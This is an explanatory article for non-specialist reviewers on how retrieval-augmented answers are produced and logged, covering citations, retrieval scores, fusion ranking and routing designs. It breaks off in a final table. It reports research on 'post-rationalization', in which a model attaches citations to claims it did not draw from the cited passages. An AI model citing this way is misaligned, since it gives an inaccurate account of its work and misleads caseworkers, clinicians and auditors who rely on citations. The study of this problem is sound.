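# Explaining retrieval-augmented answers to the people who review them

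## How a retrieval-augmented answer is made, and what a reviewer can ask about it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions using a language model and a searchable collection of documents. A retriever searches the collection and returns a ranked list of passages that seem relevant to the question. A language model, called the generator, then writes an answer from the question and the passages it receives, often with bracketed numbers that point back to them. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which paired a model's parametric memory (what it can state from its training, without reading anything) with a searchable store of text outside the model. The outside store was attractive because its owner could replace it as the world changed and people could inspect what the system had looked up.

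Inspection matters most to reviewers, the people who must accept, correct or reject an answer, usually without training in machine learning. A housing caseworker decides whether to pass an answer on to a tenant, a clinician whether to act on an answer about two drugs, a lawyer whether to cite an authority in a filing, and an editor whether to print a claim. An auditor later decides whether the housing office should have relied on such answers at all. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) illustrate the stakes with lawyers who rely on fabricated cases and clinicians who act on wrong information. They add that checkable sources matter most to people who cannot easily assess the documents themselves. Those people are therefore also the least able to test the citations they are given.

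### From documents to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text and cuts it into passages, known in the technical literature as chunks. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words) and lets neighbouring passages overlap a little. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes this as fast and predictable but prone to splitting a thought. In a book of rules, for example, a deadline can land in one passage and its exception in the next. Some systems therefore cut where a language model's uncertainty suggests a change of subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also advises keeping headings, dates and authorship with each passage. Dates matter to a reviewer because, without them, a rule and its replacement can look alike.

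The system then needs a way to find passages by meaning. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) explains that a model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar vectors tend to come up together in a search. The same model turns each question into a vector, and the retriever returns the *k* closest passages by some measure of similarity. Keyword search matches words instead, and many systems keep both kinds of index so that a search can find an exact reference number as well as a paraphrase.

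A system often searches with different text from what the person typed. It may rewrite the question, split it into smaller ones, add related terms, or draft a hypothetical answer and search for passages that resemble it. *From Issues to Insights* (2026) describes a system that explains software problems from issue reports. A language model first rephrases the user's query in several ways, and the system searches with each version.

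Some systems also have a router, a component that decides whether to search, where to search, or which model or tool should handle the question. Systems without one send every question down the same path. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report on a September 2025 research seminar, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues contrast this fixed path with dynamic systems, in which the generator may start further searches while it works. A reviewer of a dynamic system may therefore have a series of searches to look at, rather than the single search made on a fixed path.

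The system next selects which of the retrieved passages to give the generator. A second model, the reranker, often reorders the retriever's list first. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, used a keyword method to fetch the top 30 for each question, reranked them, and gave the generator the best five. The generator never received the other 25. A system may also remove duplicates at this stage, look for passages that cover different sides of the question, or favour recent sources.

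For each answer, the generator receives only the context, which consists of the selected passages, the question and the operator's instructions. Its parametric memory, which comes from training, can still influence the answer even when the instructions tell it to use only the numbered passages.

### An invented case

In an invented example, a caseworker at a housing office asks its system how long a tenant has to appeal a rent increase. The system replies, "A tenant has 30 days to appeal a rent increase [2]". The router has sent the question to the office's internal rules index instead of a web search, and the generator has received five passages, also invented.

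| Passage | What it is | Deadline it gives |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A superseded rule | 21 days |
| P2 | The 2025 amendment | 30 days |
| P3 | An appeal form | none |
| P4 | A 2025 leaflet for tenants | 30 days |
| P5 | An unrelated passage | none |

The caseworker sees one sentence and a number in brackets. She can ask four different things about them:

- What did the system search and read?
- Does the cited passage support the claim?
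- Did that passage influence the claim?
- Is the claim true?

If all goes well, the system searched the right index, P2 gives 30 days, the generator took the number from P2, and 30 days is the law. But some of these can be true when others are false, as small changes to the invented case show.

Suppose the generator would have written "30 days" even without any passages, because the amendment was in its training text. P2 still supports the claim and the claim is still true, but P2 had no part in producing it. Or suppose the generator took the number from the leaflet, P4, and put [2] after it anyway. The screen looks the same in both cases.

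Suppose the answer had been "21 days [1]". P1 supports that claim, and the generator may well have taken it from there, but the claim is false because P1 is no longer the rule. The reviewer would need the list of what the generator received to see that it included the amendment. Even the original answer could be supported but false if the legislature had moved the deadline to 45 days last month and nobody had updated the index. Hagen and colleagues list among the risks of RAG that content may be outdated and that the generated text can present it as current. By contrast, "30 days [3]" would be a true claim with a useless citation, since the appeal form gives no deadline.

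If P2 is the rule in force, applies to this tenant and supports the claim, then the claim is true, however the generator arrived at it. So for this one letter, perhaps a caseworker shouldn't care whether P2 influenced the claim. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) argues that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" when it agrees with a claim it did not produce, but that seems too strong where the passage is itself the governing rule.

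Influence matters more for later answers. Once the office loads a new amendment giving 45 days, a generator that takes its deadlines from the passages will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may keep giving 30. An auditor who wants to know whether updating the index will update the advice therefore has to ask about influence. So does a reviewer who ends up treating the citation as a reason to believe the answer because the documents are too long or technical to check properly. Wallat and colleagues make this case for legal and medical questions, where judging support can require a close understanding of the documents.

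### Supported citations and faithful ones

A supported citation is one whose passage backs the claim it is attached to. Papers often call this citation correctness. A faithful citation is a supported citation whose passage also influenced the claim. The vocabulary can trip a reader up, because some earlier papers used "faithfulness" for support alone, and Wallat and colleagues wrote their definition partly to separate the two. For them, a citation that links a statement to a document is faithful when it meets three conditions:

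1. The document is among those the system retrieved and gave to the model as context.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A claim does not have to be true for its citation to be faithful, so "21 days [1]" in the invented case can faithfully cite a rule that is no longer in force. Influence alone is not enough either. If the generator misreads a passage and makes a false claim as a result, the citation is not faithful, because the passage does not support the claim.

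Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one with a question about the capital of Germany. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another mentions only that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already had the answer from training and cites that document because it agrees with the answer, the output is identical, but the citation is not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, which means attaching a citation to a claim the model produced without relying on the cited passage. Post-rationalization can also produce a visibly wrong citation, as when the model cites the nightlife document only because it contains the word "Berlin". Abbas and colleagues use the term only for citations that are correct but not faithful,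 which excludes the nightlife citation. Estimates of how often citations fail to reflect where a claim came from range from about 1% of claims to more than half of citations, depending on the model and the test.

Causal effect is hard to observe, and Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract. They give two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or base the same statement on other evidence or on memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents to the context, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

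The alteration test cannot always show whether the generator used a passage. If a reviewer changes the 30 in P2 to 45, the generator might still write 30 because P4 also gives that number. From the output alone, the reviewer could not tell whether the generator had ignored P2 all along. The test with irrelevant documents is also limited because, as the paper acknowledges, it assumes that the extra text does not itself change how the model arrives at its answer.

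Besides support and faithfulness, Wallat and colleagues ask that citations be appropriate and cover the key points. In one of their examples, a reader asks how long a character in a novel spends in a coma. The answer has citations on "novel" and on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", the only thing the reader wanted to know. The equivalent in the housing office would be a citation on "tenant" and none on "30 days".

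### Corroboration and contribution

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) drew a similar distinction while working on a broader problem. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, they noted that two fields used the word "attribution" for different things. They call one corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that back up an output, and the other contributive attribution, which looks for training data that led the model to produce it.

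Corroboration, in their scheme, is a yes-or-no relation between a claim and a source. It may require the exact words, a valid paraphrase, or only that the claim follows from the source. It does not depend on which model wrote the claim, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence from a different model. A caseworker can therefore check P2 against the claim without access to the system.

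A source's contribution is the difference it made to the model's answer. The original definition concerns training and compares the answer with the one a model trained without the source would have given. An appendix extends the definition to text in the context, comparing the answer with the one the model would have given if the source had not been there. One version of the test compares meaning. The source scores 1 if the answer produced without it no longer establishes the original claim, and 0 if it still does. For example, suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed, because the vaguer statement does not establish the precise one. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because only the wording has changed.

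*ContextCite* (2024) applies the contributive idea directly to the context and gives a good reason for doing so. If a model misreads the context and writes a false statement, a search for support may find nothing, but a search for causes can lead a reviewer to the sentence the model misread. In a variant of the invented case, the appeal form might say that the office takes 14 days to reply, and the generator might turn this into a 14-day limit for the tenant. P3 would then have caused a claim that no passage supports.

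A faithful citation, in these terms, points to a passage that both corroborates the claim and contributed to it. Van Dort and Heuss distinguish whether a source could support a claim from whether it did cause it. Comparing the texts can show only support. Testing for causation by removing passages can also mislead. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that knowledge in the model's weights can mask the effect of a passage that supplies the same fact.

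### Citations written with the answer, and citations added later

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the bracketed number "a promise about provenance". How reliable that promise is depends partly on when the system attaches the number and which part of the system does so.

In many systems the generator writes citations as part of the answer, because its instructions or training call for them. Wallat and colleagues class such citations as self-explanations, meaning accounts of an output that a model writes along with the output. Reasoning text, the steps a model sets out on the way to an answer, is another kind. The generator produced the bracketed 2 in the invented answer as text, just as it produced "30 days", and no other component recorded that it relied on P2. The number may be accurate, but its presence doesn't establish that, and van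 Dort and Heuss found signs in one small model that deciding to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer.

A model that generates citations with its answer may do so in several steps. Cohere's Command R+, the model that Wallat and colleagues tested, first predicts which retrieved documents are relevant, then predicts which ones it should cite, writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them.

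Other systems write the answer first and find sources for it afterwards. *VeriCite* (2025) describes the usual techniques, which match the wording of each sentence against the retrieved passages or use an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text supports another. If the checker works, the cited passages will support the answer, but they are not selected for having influenced it. Some designs run a new search once the answer exists, so the cited document may never have been in the context, in which case the citation fails the first of Wallat and colleagues' conditions. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) reports that, of the published approaches that draw on sources outside the model, 58% retrieve them before generation and only 18% look for evidence after the response exists.

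Wallat and colleagues call citations added after the answer is written "unfaithful to the model by design". That description fits methods that compare the finished text with passages, but not every method that adds citations afterward. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes some that trace sources through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. These methods use evidence from the process that produced the answer, though they may misinterpret it.

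Adding or checking citations after the answer is written may still be the better choice for a reviewer who mainly wants to check claims. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two annotators from a university library judged that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers when the system added or checked citations afterwards, and in 69% when the model wrote them with the text. Both figures are averages over methods and datasets.

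The automatic scores were less uniform. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citations written with the text scored 94% for correctness but 27% for coverage, the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer. Citations added later scored 75% and 74%. The gap between 94% and 27% is hard to interpret because the paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words, and recall feeds into the correctness score. The paper recommends adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing during generation for work that needs great precision, such as strict claim verification. Its measures of citation quality all test whether the system cited suitable sources, not whether those sources shaped the answer. The recommendation may therefore suit the caseworker with a letter to send, but it is of little use to the auditor.

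## What the logs show: retrieved documents and their scores

The bracketed numbers in an answer identify only the passages the system cited. To see what else it searched and read, a reviewer needs the trace, the stored record of what the pipeline did for that answer. The citations and the trace can differ greatly. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, uses about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled models to estimate the gap between the relevant web pages a model read and the pages it cited. It reports that Google's Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. Potthast (2026) points out that even when a citation exists, it is often unclear which sources the system discarded in favour of the cited one.

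A housing office that runs its own system can log every stage, rather than depending on what a provider chooses to disclose, as users of a public chatbot must.

### What a trace contains

The table shows what the trace of the invented housing answer might hold. The last column relates each item to the caseworker's four questions.

| Item | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
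| Original query | "How long does a tenant have to appeal a rent increase?" | What the system searched for |
| Rewritten query | "tenant appeal deadline rent increase" | What the system searched for |
| Filters and access rights | Rules index, current and archived; documents open to caseworkers | What the search could and could not find |
| Candidates and scores | 20 passages from each of two searches, with the rank and score at each stage | What the system found and how it ordered it |
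| Passages cut off | Everything below fifth place | What the generator did not read |
| Exact context | Instructions, question and full text of P1 to P5 | What the generator read; whether P2 supports "30 days" |
| Dates and status | P1 superseded, P2 in force | Whether the claim is true |
| Versions and settings | Index, embedding model, prompt, generator, sampling values | Whether someone can rerun the answer and test influence |

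The two queries are the easiest items for a non-specialist to use. If the system had rewritten the caseworker's question as "rent increase notice period", the search would have returned how much notice a landlord must give, which is a different deadline. The answer might then have given the wrong deadline with a cited passage that supported it. A caseworker could spot the mistake by reading one line of the trace.

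Access filters are easier to overlook. If the office had put the 2025 amendment in a folder that caseworkers cannot open, the system would answer from the old rule, and the list of passages would not show that a newer one existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore includes the access filter in the basic record of a search, along with the passages, the documents they came from and their similarity scores. Without a record of the filter, an auditor could not explain why two members of staff got different answers to the same question.

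*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a research platform that treats each search result as an "evidence snapshot", with the original query, any rewritten query, the identifiers of papers and passages, the scores and the source details. It recommends that working systems also record the index version, who made the request and when, what the result was for, and which evidence the system selected or ignored. The ignored evidence can matter as much as the selected evidence. Suppose a sixth invented passage gives tenants in subsidised housing 60 days to appeal. If the system passes only the other five to the generator, the exception is left out, and a reviewer who sees only the final context won't know that the office had it on file.

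The log should hold the text given to the generator, not just a pointer to the document, because someone may edit the document later and many systems shorten passages to make them fit. In one audit, *RAG-Stress* (2026), a study of how far models rely on the evidence they receive, capped the main document at 256 tokens and each of three distracting documents at 120. After such a cut, a document's identifier doesn't establish that the generator received the relevant sentence.

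*ragR* (2026) describes an R package that does store the retrieved text. Each log entry contains the question, the final prompt, the answer, the collection name, the identifiers and full text of the retrieved passages, the names of the two models, and a timestamp. A reviewer could therefore read exactly what the generator received. But the log does not include retrieval scores or an index version, so the reviewer could not tell how close another passage came to being selected or whether the index has changed since.

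A document's date and status may be the most useful additions for a reviewer deciding whether a claim is true. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested this with language models as the reviewers. The models had to catch answers that relied on the wrong version of a document, and a catch counted only if the model gave the right reason. Even when shown both versions, two of the more capable models, Qwen2.5-14B and a Google Gemma model, flagged correct answers at least as often as they caught faulty ones. Adding a line with the document's status raised the share of faults caught by 45 percentage points for Qwen and 40 for Gemma.

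The line did not help every model as much. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0% to 11%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 46% to 82%, but it also raised false alarms on 44% of the matched correct answers. People may do better or worse than these models, but the caseworker faces the same task with P1 and P2.

### What it takes to replay an answer

An auditor may want to rerun an old answer, for example to remove a passage and see whether the deadline changes. That test works only if the unchanged version can first reproduce the original answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists four things that each response depends on: the prompt, the retrieved context, the prompt template and the model's configuration. It adds the identity and version of the embedding model, which turns text into vectors, because changing that model silently invalidates every earlier similarity comparison. If a passage's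 logged score falls from 0.82 in January to 0.74 in June, the embedding model may have changed while the passage and the question stayed the same.

The search is often easier to repeat than the generated answer. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) tested the fast algorithms that find close vectors without comparing every one, and found that they can return identical results run after run. Changing the numerical precision (how many digits the computer keeps) changed the vectors, so the log should record that setting too. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) ran 1,800 retrievals twice, each time from an empty cache, and got byte-for-byte identical results, with the same documents in the same order.

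Generation is harder to repeat, because a model may choose its words partly at random. *Same Agent, Different Answers* studied how changes to a collection change the answers. It sent every prompt twice with the same evidence, 4,800 answers in all, to measure how much the answers varied without such changes. A later replication could not attribute differences to the model alone, because the model and the serving interface had both changed and nobody had recorded the provider's default sampling values, which control the randomness.

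*RAG-Stress* reports that its audit records lack the exact tokens of each prompt, the reason each output stopped, and fingerprints of the inference code for one of its two models. Because outputs were limited to 20 tokens, the missing stop reasons make it harder to tell a finished answer from one cut off by the limit.

If a provider withdraws the model, no log can guarantee an exact replay, but an auditor can still repeat part of the process. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates four stages (preparing documents, retrieving passages, packing them into the context, and generating the answer) so that it can trace an error to one of them. In the housing office, an auditor could rerun the search without the old generator, using a saved copy of the index, and check that it returns P1 to P5.

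### How a system calculates its scores

Keyword search usually relies on BM25, a formula that gives a passage points for containing the words of the query, with more points for rare words. For a query *q* and a passage *d*, it adds up the following over each word *t* in the query:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the length of the passage, and *L* is the average length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b, often about 1.2 and 0.75, control how quickly repetition stops earning points and how much a long passage loses. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is the weight for rarity. In a common version,

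IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where *N* is the number of passages in the index and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose the invented index has 10,000 passages, of which 100 contain "appeal" and 6,000 contain "rent". A passage of average length that uses each word once gets 4.60 points for "appeal" and 0.51 for "rent". If it uses "appeal" three times, the 4.60 becomes 7.23. The formula takes no account of whether the passage is still in force.

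Vector search usually compares the query's vector with each passage's by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The part before the division sign multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the part after it multiplies their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is higher when the vectors point in similar directions. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) used this measure to pick the three closest text passages for each question.

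Two rules that differ only in a number, such as "21" instead of "30", tend to have very similar vectors, so similarity is a poor way to tell a rule from its replacement. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes a severe form of this problem in financial reports, which contain thousands of nearly identical numbers. The year and the units are often in a header some distance above the figure, so when the system cuts the report into passages, a figure can end up in one passage and its year in another.

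A reranker processes the query and a passage together, which is slower than comparing vectors, so systems usually apply it to a short list of passages. Its raw output *s* can be any number. Some systems use the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), to convert it to a value between 0 and 1, which turns a raw score of 2 into 0.88. The conversion alone doesn't make the score a probability, even though it falls in the same range.

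A system that runs both a keyword search and a vector search has to merge two lists whose scores are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion discards the scores and keeps only the positions:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in each list)

The 60 is a customary constant that an operator can change. In the invented case, the two searches produce this result:

| Passage | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Fusion score |
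|---|---|---|---|
| P1, superseded rule | 2 | 2 | 0.0323 |
| P2, 2025 amendment | 4 | 1 | 0.0320 |
| P3, appeal form | 1 | 5 | 0.0318 |
| P4, leaflet | 3 | 3 | 0.0317 |
| P5, unrelated passage | 5 | 4 | 0.0310 |

P1 scores 1/62 + 1/62 and P2 scores 1/61 + 1/64, so P1, the superseded rule, ranks first by less than 0.0003. If P2 had come third in the keyword search and P4 fourth, P2 would have ranked above P1, with 0.03227 to 0.03226. P2 would also have ranked above P1 if the operator had set the constant to 1 instead of 60, with 0.70 to 0.67. The law is the same in all these versions, but the order depends on small technical choices that a caseworker has no reason to know about.

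### Why a score is not a measure of confidence

A caseworker who saw 0.0323 beside P1 might take it for 3% confidence, or might notice only that P1 has the highest number, and neither reading would help her. A passage ranked first in both searches gets the highest possible fusion score, 2/61 or 0.0328, even if the collection has no answer to the question. P5 is unrelated, yet its score is 96% of P1's.

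BM25 scores partly reflect how well the words match, but they are not comparable between questions. A longer question has more word scores to add up, and rare words can raise the total. Scores can also change as passages are added to the index. If the office loads 900 more passages that all contain "appeal", the weight of that word in the invented index falls from 4.60 to 2.39, and the same passage gets a lower score for the same question. Cosine similarities have fixed limits, but their typical values depend on the embedding model. A similarity of 0.75 might be common for unrelated texts under one model and rare under another.

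An operator can try to turn scores into probabilities by calibrating them. The operator collects past questions and passages, asks people which passages answered the questions, and adjusts the scores until people judge that about 80% of the passages scoring 0.8 did so. The calibration holds for the collection, type of question and model versions used to make it, so it needs to be redone for a new reranker or a very different index. A calibrated score also gives only the probability that a passage is relevant. P1 is highly relevant to a question about appeal deadlines, so its score could be close to 1 even when well calibrated.

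Another approach is to have a model judge each passage and search again if the results are poor. *Seek* (Bagheri, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts passages that might answer the query, a retriever uses them to find new candidates, and a separate assessor grades each candidate for relevance. The grades guide the next round of retrieval. They are more useful than fusion scores as a warning of poor results, because an assessor can give every passage a low grade, while a ranking always puts some passage first. On BRIGHT, a benchmark in which finding the right document takes some reasoning, Seek with a 7-billion-parameter model scored 82% higher than BM25 in relative terms. That result measures ranking and doesn't establish how often a highly graded passage contains the answer.

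### What the search missed

A list of candidates contains only documents that somebody indexed and the retriever found. If nobody has loaded a new 45-day rule, the trace will not show it, even though the trace is complete and accurate. The caseworker also cannot see a document that is in the index but missing from the candidates. Bagheri notes that rerankers cannot fix this, because a system that searches once is limited to the first set of candidates.

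*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings with the US securities regulator, sorts retrieval errors into types that map well onto a trace. The necessary evidence may never enter the candidate list, it may rank so low that the system could cut it off, or it may reach the generator among misleading passages that lead the model to a wrong conclusion. An auditor who knows that P2 is the right passage can tell which of these happened by looking for it in the trace, but a caseworker who doesn't know that P2 exists can't make this check.

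A system can also retrieve the right document but miss the page or passage with the answer. In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) studied such cases in financial filings, in which the generator extrapolated from what it had. A log that lists only document titles would make these searches look successful.

Jonah and colleagues measured how often retrieval finds every source a question needs. One test used 50 questions from HotpotQA, a question set based on Wikipedia. Each question required two paragraphs, and the second could be found only through something mentioned in the first. The basic system retrieved both paragraphs for 22% of the questions. When the researchers used a graph of linked names to add up to two more passages, the share rose to 46%, and accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across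 four generators. Recall, a common measure of retrieval, would have hidden much of the problem, because their definition of recall counts a search as successful if it finds any one of the necessary sources.

The basic system's instructions told the generator to answer only from the evidence or else decline, but this did not reliably warn of missing evidence. When the evidence was incomplete, the models still answered between 35% and 71% of questions correctly on the two collections whose text is widely available, and none correctly on the third, PubLayNet. The models may have known some of the answers from training, and part of the evidence may have been enough for others. Either way, a correct answer is a weak sign that the search found everything it should have.

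An operator can't measure completeness for a live question, because that requires knowing the right sources in advance. The housing office could instead write a few dozen test questions, note which rules answer each one, and tell reviewers how often the search finds every rule a question needs. That figure would mean more to a caseworker than a score beside each passage, though it would describe the system's overall performance and not the specific answer she is reviewing.

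The ranking can also be biased in ways that are not visible in its scores. Potthast reports that language models favour machine-generated text over authentic text during retrieval. If that bias affected the housing index, a generated summary of the rules could push the rules themselves below the cut-off.

### Which of the listed passages the generator used

The trace of the invented answer shows that the generator received P1 to P5, but not which of them it used. A high rank in the list is not evidence of influence. It is hardest to tell which documents the generator used when the list contains several versions of the same record.

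*Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test of this situation by the software company Seekr. The study, written by Ben Faircloth, who leads AI strategy and research at Seekr, tested two models under three conditions, using 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
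| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The second row matters most to a reviewer because the correct statement was in the context every time. Any loss there happened after retrieval had succeeded, and a trace would have listed the right document. The loss was fairly small. Out of 80 questions, Llama got eight fewer right and Qwen four fewer, and a net change of four could easily be chance. The third row counts only the questions that the models answered, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. Seekr attributed most of the larger fall in that row to searches that selected the wrong record.

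Seekr also concluded that the models were drawing on the neighbouring statements. The accuracy figures fit that explanation but do not prove it, since extra text might cause errors in other ways. To support that conclusion, Seekr relied on attribution, a calculation of which source shaped each answer. Seekr's marketing paper, *The Hallucination Tax*, promotes a product that scores each source's influence, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

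Other work makes the general pattern plausible. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested search agents (models that decide what to look up) on the US Treasury Bulletins, where the same statistic can appear several times as officials revise it. For example, the December 2013 issue gives new values for three months that the September issue had covered. The agents often settled on the first plausible number they found, even when they were instructed to use the latest one.

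Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank* that an answer about a company's filings can be numerically correct and still rest on the wrong evidence, because similar facts recur across years, sections and firms. If a figure were the same two years running, a generator could take it from the old filing and nobody would notice until the figure changed.

The generator may also have used none of the passages. In one example from Abbas and colleagues, a model correctly answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037. They then replaced that date with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. The model still wrote 1037, citing two passages. A trace of the first answer would have listed sources that agreed with it, so a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect that the model could produce the date without them.

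## What the logs show: routing decisions and search steps

In the invented housing case, the router sent the caseworker's question to the office's rules index before the retriever had found any passages. That choice determined which documents the answer could draw on. Routers can also have the generator answer without retrieved passages, pass a question to a calculator or a different language model, allow several searches instead of one, and determine when to stop.

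The easiest router to explain is a written rule. For example, the housing office could send every question that contains the word "rent" to the rules index. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early method that searches only when the names in a question are rare. With a written rule, the log can include the rule that was applied, which is the actual reason for the decision. Many later routers are trained models, and their logs contain a label or a number instead.

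### Three designs from 2023 and 2024

Adaptive-RAG first uses a small language model to label each question by how much searching it needs. The system then answers questions labeled A without searching, those labeled B with one search, and those labeled C with several.

To create training labels, Jeong and colleagues tried all three strategies on 400 questions from each of six datasets. Each question got the label of the simplest strategy that answered it correctly. If all three failed, the question got a B when its dataset needed one document per question and a C when it needed several. An A therefore means that a particular generator could answer such questions from memory at the time, but the answer may still need checking against a document. A question about an appeal deadline could earn an A under the old rule and keep it after the rule changed.

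The classifier matched these labels on 54.5% of test questions. It correctly labelled only 31% of the questions that needed no search and sent the rest to one or more searches, which mostly wastes time. Questions labelled C took 27 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for those labelled B. Skipping a needed search matters more to a reviewer. About 10% of the questions that needed one search were labelled A, so the system answered them without retrieving anything.

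Searching is not always safer, though. One test question asked which company had adopted a flat, sans serif logo in its first major logo change since 1999. Adaptive-RAG labelled the question A and correctly answered Google without searching. Another system searched, found text about Microsoft, and answered Microsoft.

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained the generator itself to decide. Along with ordinary words, it produces special marks that control the search and grade the draft:

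1. Before each sentence, the model predicts a mark for whether to search.
2. If the system searches, the model grades each passage as relevant or irrelevant and drafts a separate next sentence from each one.
3. It marks each draft as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported by its passage, and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5.
4. The system ranks the drafts and continues from the best ones.

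The system searches when the share of probability for "yes" exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.2 for most tasks. If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and the alternatives total 0.28, the share for "yes" is 0.12 / 0.40, or 0.30, so the system searches even though not searching was more probable. A log entry that gives only "search: yes" would not show how close the decision was or which option was more probable.

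The ranking of drafts uses a sum:

score = probability of the sentence + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Each of the last three terms is the probability of the best mark divided by the total probability of all marks of its kind. In the invented case, the model might draft "21 days" from P1, the superseded rule, and "30 days" from P2, the amendment, and each passage fully supports the draft based on it. If the support term were 0.95 for P1 and 0.90 for P2, and everything else were equal, the system would choose the superseded deadline, and its log would accurately record that answer as "fully supported".

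The marks are also not an independent check. Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 produce example judgements, trained a critic model to imitate them, and used the critic to label the generator's training text. Human annotators reviewed a small sample of outputs and mostly agreed with the relevance and support marks.

The third design, Corrective RAG, puts a separate model between the retriever and the generator. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained an evaluator to score how relevant each passage is to the question. Two thresholds turn the scores into one of three grades, and each grade triggers an action:

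- Correct: at least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system splits the passages into short strips, drops the irrelevant ones, and gives the rest to the generator.
- Incorrect: every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all, rewrites the question as keywords, and searches the web.
- Ambiguous: anything else. The system combines the filtered passages with web results.

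These names are easy to misread because "Correct" describes the search, not the answer. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with free components and reported how often each grade led to a right answer. These figures come from testing the version without web search on 1,385 questions about little-known subjects.

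| Grade | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

A "Correct" grade was a fairly good sign overall that the answer was right. But the three grades do not form a scale of reliability, since answers graded "Ambiguous" were right less often than those graded "Incorrect". The reliability of a "Correct" grade also varied widely by type of question. For questions about a person's religion, "Correct" was the most common grade, yet only 5% of the answers were right. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer.

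The thresholds explain part of the pattern. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the thresholds for this dataset were 0.59 and −0.99. A search would therefore count as "Ambiguous" whether its best passage scored −0.9 or 0.5, and a reviewer would need the scores to tell the two cases apart.

The evaluator also seems to depend heavily on names. Yalavarthi used a method that divides a score among the words that produced it. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of his biography and lowered that of a text about mitochondria. That analysis covers only nine examples, but a larger result is consistent with it. On school science questions, which rarely contain a person's name, the evaluator graded 88.3% as "Ambiguous". The caseworker's housing question has no names either, so the same evaluator might send it to the web even when the right rule has already been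 retrieved.

### What newer systems record

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches Self-RAG and Corrective RAG, but its version of Corrective RAG falls back to web search whenever no passage is graded "Correct". In the original, an "Ambiguous" grade keeps the filtered passages and adds web results. The same grade in two logs can therefore stand for different actions, so an auditor needs to know the rule each system was using as well as the grade.

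In much of the research since 2025, search agents make these decisions, including when to stop. Their traces usually include some reasoning written before each step, which the traces of the older designs lack.

| Design | Recorded decision | Number behind it | Reason in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RAG | A, B or C | Probability of each label, if stored | None |
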